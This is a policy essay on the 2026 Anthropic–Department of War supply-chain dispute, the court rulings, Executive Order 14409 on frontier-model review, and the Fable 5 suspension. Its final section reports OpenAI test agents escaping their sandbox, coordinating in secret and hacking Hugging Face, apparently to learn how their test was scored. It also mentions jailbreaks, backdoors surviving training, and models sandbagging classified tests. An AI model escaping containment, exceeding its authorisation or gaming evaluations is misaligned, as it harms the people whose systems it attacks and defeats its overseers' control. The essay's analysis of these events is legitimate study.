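While the White House was trying to stop states from setting rules for AI companies, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets agencies exclude a supplier when somebody might sabotage or manipulate its product.

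Officials spoke of sabotage, but underneath they feared depending on a supplier that the state could not command. They designated Anthropic under two different laws. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the first designation and another had upheld the second.

### Two limits and a deadline

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. The department also cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms let the armed forces use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare,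 in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, a lawyer and former Uber executive, knew a lot about business deals and had once assisted a defense secretary, but he had not worked in AI research.

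Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that existing law did not address what AI made possible. For instance, an agency can buy, often without a warrant, location data that phone apps collect, and a model could turn millions of such records into profiles of individuals. He also said that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

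On 9 January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating the company as too dangerous to use. He might instead treat it as too important to do without, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

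Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept them. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unconnected with defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

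Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the two laws, from September 2025. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Who assessed the risk

Michael wrote the department's four-page case against Anthropic on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "backdoors". He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust.

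The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence, not Michael, to supply a risk assessment before the secretary uses the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Michael told the court that his own office had taken over AI assessments after reorganisations in 2025 because of its expertise. But nobody had amended the regulations or claimed that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

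Michael's explanation has some basis, since a research office may well understand AI better than an intelligence office does. But he was also negotiating the contract, and the threat of a designation gave him leverage. An intelligence official would not have had that conflict of interest when judging how dangerous the company was.

The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*), is less strict about authorship. An agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must normally review any risk assessment that a designated agency has supplied, then make a joint recommendation. The agency head can act before completing these steps if there is an urgent national-security interest, and Hegseth declared that there was.

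The government stopped defending Michael's main technical claim, which he made to the court on 17 March, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after handing over a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude does not change by itself after delivery, and to replace it Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By 24 March Michael was writing only about risks from future versions, and government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Michael could have learned how delivery worked by asking the company before he wrote his memo.

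The worry about future versions is stronger. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, and Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. A developer might therefore be able to plant a flaw that the department's tests would miss. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so this was not a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

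Three incidents remained. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. And Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an attack would have good reason to think this gave the company a veto.

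### Two laws with different words

Congress wrote the first law in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second dates from 2018 and applies across the executive branch. Suppliers have to challenge exclusions under the two laws in different courts. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that the 2018 law lets a supplier petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic sued there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

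| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What agencies can protect | The military's national-security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
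| Who advises on the risk | Under secretary for intelligence, by regulation | Acquisition and information chiefs, jointly |
| Alternatives | The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, had already suspended the § 3252 designation and the wider bans on 26 March. In her August order, she first addressed motive. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without them. Lin found that Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", along with Michael's complaints about the press, showed that the statements were a substantial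 reason, and that the government had not met its burden. At the July hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin also stressed that the ban came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set the date of 27 February two days before Amodei refused. The officials' language is a better guide to what had angered them.

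She also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before excluding it. Officials can act first in an emergency, such as to freeze a terrorist group's money before it disappears. But the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which made an emergency hard to believe. If told the reasons, Anthropic could also have corrected the mistake about remote access in a single letter.

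Lin read the statute's terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing hidden, hostile acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to leave. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found the procedure faulty because the wrong official had written the assessment and Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of milder measures.

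Finally, she thought the stated reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". By April officials were also discussing how the government could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, after government lawyers admitted that no statute allowed it. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to hire another company. In March, Lin (2026) had likewise written that her injunction did not require the department to use Anthropic's products.

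### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable". Both remarks are fair descriptions of large language models, including those made by Anthropic's competitors.

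On 25 September Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the government in case No. 26-1049, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word, because it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and training shapes the model's design and how it works. He read the statute's phrase "any person" to include a supplier acting openly. Because people can manipulate something without meaning harm, he concluded that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons, and that the government does not have to prove a bad motive.

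Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, relied on the old rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. If an airport sign bans "guns, knives and other objects", passengers may still carry books. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should likewise cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

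The majority can point out that Congress chose broader language in 2018 than in 2010, presumably for a reason. A commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whether the reason is malice or principle. The episode at the Centers for Disease Control supports this concern better than it supports Michael's talk of sabotage, because a well-meant restriction got in the agency's way.

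Henderson has the better argument about consequences. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a nerve agent, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The definition would then do little to separate risky suppliers from safe ones, and officials could decide whom to exclude on other grounds. National Law Review adds that a software company could meet the definition merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

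Katsas's opinion for the majority also depends on restrictions that Anthropic trained into the model, a detail that gets little attention in the political argument. Lin's order, by contrast, describes the two limits in the military's terms of use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Training may leave a model unable to do a forbidden task, whereas a contract term doesn't change what the model can do. A developer that kept its limits entirely in the contract might therefore have a better defence under § 4713, though Henderson feared that the ruling would apply to such limits too.

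### How much the judges deferred

The two rulings on the statutes can both be right because the statutes are worded differently. Katsas himself accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. The courts conflict more sharply on the Constitution, where the degree of judicial deference mattered.

Lin agreed that she owed the executive deference on national security, but she wanted a reason that was specific to Anthropic and that the department's conduct didn't contradict. She could check most of this without knowing anything about AI, by comparing dates, job titles and emails. When the case depended on a technical fact, whether Anthropic could access a model after it was deployed, the government offered no evidence to rebut written statements from the company's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work.

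The majority in Washington mainly asked whether Hegseth had stayed within his authority. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority concluded that he "did not transgress any limits" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. It accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It also accepted that he needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it received the formal determination on 19 March, ten days after going to court.

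The courts drew opposite conclusions from the department's decision to keep negotiating. The majority thought officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions would not have kept seeking its business, as they had through years of public advocacy by the company, while Lin thought officials who truly feared sabotage would have ended the talks. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests instead that he used the designation as a bargaining threat and then had to carry it out. If so, the fear of sabotage is implausible, but it doesn't follow that he cared much about Anthropic's general views on AI.

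The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, and a dispute over one contract can hardly explain measures that broad. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713, which looks more like an ordinary choice of supplier. Katsas doubted that even this exclusion had hurt Anthropic much, since investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion. Lin had dismissed similar evidence because her injunction was protecting the company by then, but that injunction did not cover the § 4713 exclusion.

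Anthropic has won in one court but remains shut out of the department's systems. Contractors still cannot use Claude for work covered by the surviving order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In California, Lin's permanent injunction stands, and National Law Review reports no further action there.

### Who decides what the armed forces may do?

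Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The principle is serious despite the insults around it, and Dahl's argument against guardians supports it. Amodei's expertise in language models gives him no special insight into when a country may kill or spy, and voters cannot remove him if he decides badly.

In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges, former service secretaries, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic. The docket lists one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to military operations while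 keeping control over lawful uses. An army that buys from dozens of such suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would struggle to plan.

This principle supports finding another supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many. It gives much less support to barring private companies from dealing with Anthropic. It also doesn't settle who speaks for the voters. In practice, the department's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, so "all lawful uses" is less deferential to the law than it sounds. Congress is elected too, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces.

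One of the two arguments for a supplier's right to refuse is about knowledge. A crane maker states how much its crane can lift, and a government cannot change that limit by virtue of having been elected. Anthropic had contributory expertise in how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserved weight. But it lacked the department's knowledge of weapons and combat, and both sides would need to test a complete weapon before anyone could say whether it was reliable enough. Even if the department had offered to take Claude as it was and accept responsibility for the results, that would not have fully answered Amodei's objection, because the people a faulty weapon might kill would not have agreed to those terms.

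The argument from knowledge hardly applies to surveillance. Critics are worried because Claude might be good at it. Whether a democracy should let its agencies compile profiles of its citizens is a question of values, and an AI company has no more standing on it than anyone else.

Anthropic has to defend that limit with the other argument, that a private party may decline to sell a service it considers wrong. Lawyers and printers do this every day. Such a refusal becomes troubling when the seller has no competitors, because it then works as a rule for everyone. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, a handful of companies would in effect have set American policy on autonomous weapons. They had not all done so in February 2026, and OpenAI's announcement showed that the department could quickly find a replacement, though moving classified systems to it would still take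 months.

Both principles can therefore hold in a market with several suppliers. The government decides what it wants to do, the company decides what it is willing to sell, and if they disagree, they stop doing business. Lawfare took a similar position soon after the designation, arguing that Claude did raise concerns about reliability as a supplier but that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allowed.

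### What Congress left open

Judges spent months on the meaning of "manipulate" because Congress had never said whether a supplier's open restrictions count as a supply-chain risk. One sentence in either statute could have settled the question. Congress could also have legislated on the two uses directly. The department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own policy. A law could set a minimum level of human control, or restrict what agencies may do with data they buy about Americans. With such laws in place, Anthropic would have conceded less by agreeing to "all lawful uses". If Congress had instead debated and approved the two uses, Anthropic could still have refused, but it could not have argued that the law was out of date.

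Congress could also have settled the contract terms. Instead, Hegseth demanded an "any lawful use" clause in a memorandum. Congress could require such clauses for systems that troops depend on in combat and let suppliers set limits on other systems.

Congress already had a way to check the designation. Under § 3252, the secretary must tell the relevant committees what milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's letters omitted this explanation, and Lin notes in the order that Congress did not ask for more. Just Security had urged congressional overseers to take seriously the use of a security power in an ideological dispute.

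Some members did respond. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's July hearing, reports that the next year's defence bill included a ban on designating domestic companies for declining contract terms. The ban would protect suppliers only if it covered both § 3252 and § 4713. If it changed only § 3252, it would mostly confirm what Lin decided a few weeks after the hearing, and the department could still use § 4713.

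## Who decides that a model is dangerous: Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available. It limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic feared that anyone with the model could find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on. It wanted defenders to fix those flaws before a less careful developer trained an equally capable model.

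### What the company claimed, and who could check

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It describes three that the developers have since fixed. One let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

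Anthropic's testers worried more about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn a flaw into a working tool and then combine several such tools into a complete attack.

Programmers could check the three examples because the software is open source and the fixes are public. Anthropic kept most of the other flaws secret because nobody had fixed them yet. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a written description of the flaw. When the company later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help.

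The partners could try the model on their own code, but they were hardly neutral, since several sell security products and Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free usage. Britain's AISI also tested the model and found a real advance, though only against weakly defended simulated networks. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) sided with the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. As a software developer, he could judge whether the published evidence was plausible, but that is a weaker check than testing the model.

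The claim had decent support, but Anthropic alone decided how to respond. It chose the partners, and no law required it to ask anyone. Its executives seem to have found this uncomfortable, since they suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. They also called the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

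### Banks, the Treasury and the security agencies

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. The Treasury got involved quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from about the third week of April the company worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the national cyber director, the White House science office and national security agencies on the approach that became Trump's June order. Anthropic therefore helped shape the government's response to the alarm over its own model while the Department of War was excluding the company as a security risk.

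CAISI could already test new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit theirs, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024. NIST (2026) announced the new agreements on 5 May, explaining that developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed and that the agreements allow for classified tests. Officials who wanted more had to decide whether to compel companies and which agency should be in charge.

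### The order Trump did not sign in May

Some officials at first wanted the review to be mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have required it. Others spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. By May the drafters had made the review voluntary and added a clause ruling out licences.

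The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign this version on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours before. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". That account is second-hand, but Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

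He signed the order in private on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences:

| | Draft, May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer gives the model to other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Director of its standards institute, NIST | Commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

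Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concludes that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". He is roughly right about the structure, but the shorter window matters. Anthropic went from announcing Mythos Preview to selling a public model of the same class in 63 days, so a 90-day review could have outlasted the gap between one model and the next. But the testers lost two-thirds of their time. The second change gave a cabinet member, Howard Lutnick, a formal place in the consultation but no vote.

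### How a model becomes "covered"

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process in five steps:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that defends civilian networks. A model that qualifies is a "covered frontier model".
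4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Early access to a model like Mythos is very valuable to a security company or a bank. An administration that helps choose the partners could reward its friends, and Anthropic's treatment in March shows that this worry is reasonable.

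The tests cover only cyberattacks, while Biden's order named a wider range of dangers. A model that could help someone grow a biological virus is therefore not "covered" unless it is also good at hacking. Biden also required companies to report to the government, whereas Trump asked them to voluntarily give it access to the model itself and a say in who gets it first.

The NSA is well qualified for the technical part. Its staff break into foreign networks and protect American ones, so they have contributory expertise in what makes an exploit useful. But the agency also has an interest in the result. It spies by using unknown flaws, so a model that finds them would help it, and with early access it might prefer to keep some of them open. Trump justified the early access as a defensive measure, but the order's section on frontier models does not limit the NSA to defensive use.

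Skill in hacking cannot settle where the threshold should be. Suppose the agencies run a model ten times on a test like AISI's simulated company network, and its true success rate is 30%. A rule that covers any model with at least one success would catch it about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7^10 is about 0.97. A rule that requires at least six successes would catch it about 5% of the time. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, which is a question of value in Dahl's sense. Trump gave that choice to an intelligence official, whose decision is classified.

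The licensing clause states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. It doesn't forbid officials to block a model under another law, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. The order also gives developers no new right to go to court.

Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a victory for the military-industrial complex and thought it was voluntary in name only. OpenAI welcomed the order but asked for a binding law with compulsory tests by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI may be acting out of both real concern and self-interest, because large companies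 can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

Instead, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. According to the Journal, the order was a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

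### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government soon used a compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with some safeguards removed, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong ones. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

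Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

Much of Fable's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past only this margin, so the response it obtains is probably harmless. A narrow but harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Before Fable's release, testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered Amazon's discovery minor.

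To support this, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker models found them too. In the one case where Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, all eight models tested could do the same, including a small Anthropic model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The comparison shows that what Amazon obtained was harmless, but it doesn't rule out that a more determined person could have used the same method to get something worse. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI was no longer publishing its own reports.

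Officials had some reason to act first, because if the jailbreak had been universal, every hour of delay would have given attackers more time. But banning foreigners was a poor remedy, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily and the directive, on its face, did not restrict Americans. Commerce banned foreigners because export control was the power it had. The 2018 statute behind most export controls also exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that agency actions usually get, so Anthropic would have had a harder time getting a hearing like the one Judge Lin gave it.

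On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than a hundred. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also refused ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Lutnick said the two weeks had been spent ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is a much vaguer test than whether somebody could use it to break into a computer.

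Anthropic's executives did not object to the government having such a power, but they wanted Congress to create it, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". They also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the method lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first. The scale would give officials and companies a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, though the companies drafting it make the products it would grade.

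The episode also changed what it meant for companies to share models with the NSA voluntarily. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After June, any company deciding whether to show the NSA a new model knew that the Commerce Department could take a product off the market in an afternoon.

### The August framework

Trump had given his officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the classified tests and the voluntary framework. An official told reporters that they had finished the framework on time. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the same official says the White House does not have to "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials reviewed the finished version with those companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia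 and some smaller firms. The White House did not plan to show it to anyone else, so foreign allies did not know whether they could count as trusted partners.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, they would keep the model in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access to it. The limit on employee access could matter for loss of control as well as theft, since a company can run a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

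Open models seem to fall outside the framework. That spares their developers some work, but smaller companies fear that customers will prefer rivals whose models look government-approved. The framework would also leave out the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, though their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary US review anyway.

The White House would not say when companies would begin using the framework, so the only known submissions are those that companies or reporters have disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions three from before August. Anthropic worked with officials on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI did so before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These submissions show that the largest American developers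 were cooperating, but they give little evidence of how officials would treat a company that refused.

### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy depends on which part of the system an official wants to hide.

| Part | Status in August 2026 | What an attacker could learn | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | Which methods of attack work, and where defences are weak | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
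| Threshold | Classified | Roughly which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking | Whether it is sensible, and the same for every company |
| Definitions and procedure | Unclassified but unpublished | Very little | Whether officials follow their own rules |
| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished | Whom to break into to reach the model | Whether officials favour their friends |

The argument for secrecy is strong for the test tasks. A realistic test may contain unfixed flaws or the NSA's own techniques, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them on purpose and escape review. The argument is weaker for the threshold. An attacker would learn something from knowing that a model had passed, but Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. It had also named its eleven launch partners, apparently without thinking that this put them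 in much danger.

There is hardly any argument for keeping the definitions and the procedure secret. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide what counts as a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He works at the libertarian Cato Institute and dislikes most regulation, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants much more of it, made nearly the same complaint.

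Secrecy does the most harm when the testers are wrong. Outside researchers regularly find mistakes in published AI tests, such as questions with faulty answers or tasks that a model can pass by a trick. The government chooses which developers and researchers see the NSA's assessments, and nobody else outside the government can check the agency's tests for such mistakes. A model that passes a flawed test looks safe, and a company could then cite a government review that no customer or court has read.

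Congress could check some of this. Members of the intelligence committees can ask to see classified material, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did after 1946, but they can't easily show it to an independent scientist to ask whether it makes sense. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give the job to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still need the NSA's help with the hardest cyber tests, but CAISI's agreements show that a civilian office can arrange classified tests. The framework would be easier to open to scrutiny because it isn't classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published it by 10 September.

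## Autumn 2026: rogue agents, a voluntary accord and an intelligence chief in charge of AI

The NSA's classified tests measure what a model could do for somebody trying to break into a computer. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's computers without anybody telling them to. People had argued about loss of control for years with few real examples. By October President Trump had put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy.

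### What people knew, and when

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Event or disclosure |
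|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Late July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests dating back to April |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports on the July attack |

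The victim went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also got into four other online services, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked a company. According to CNA, developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

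One explanation for these incidents is carelessness. Anthropic and Meta had both misconfigured their tests, which gave the models internet access, and better containment would prevent that. The other explanation is that the agents pursued a goal by means their developer never intended, and that better models will do this more effectively. The July attack fits both explanations. OpenAI had failed to contain the agents, but that doesn't explain why hundreds of them cooperated on something outside their task. Because that task was hacking, the attack is weaker evidence of how agents would behave when given ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

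### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published three days later, reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to respond.

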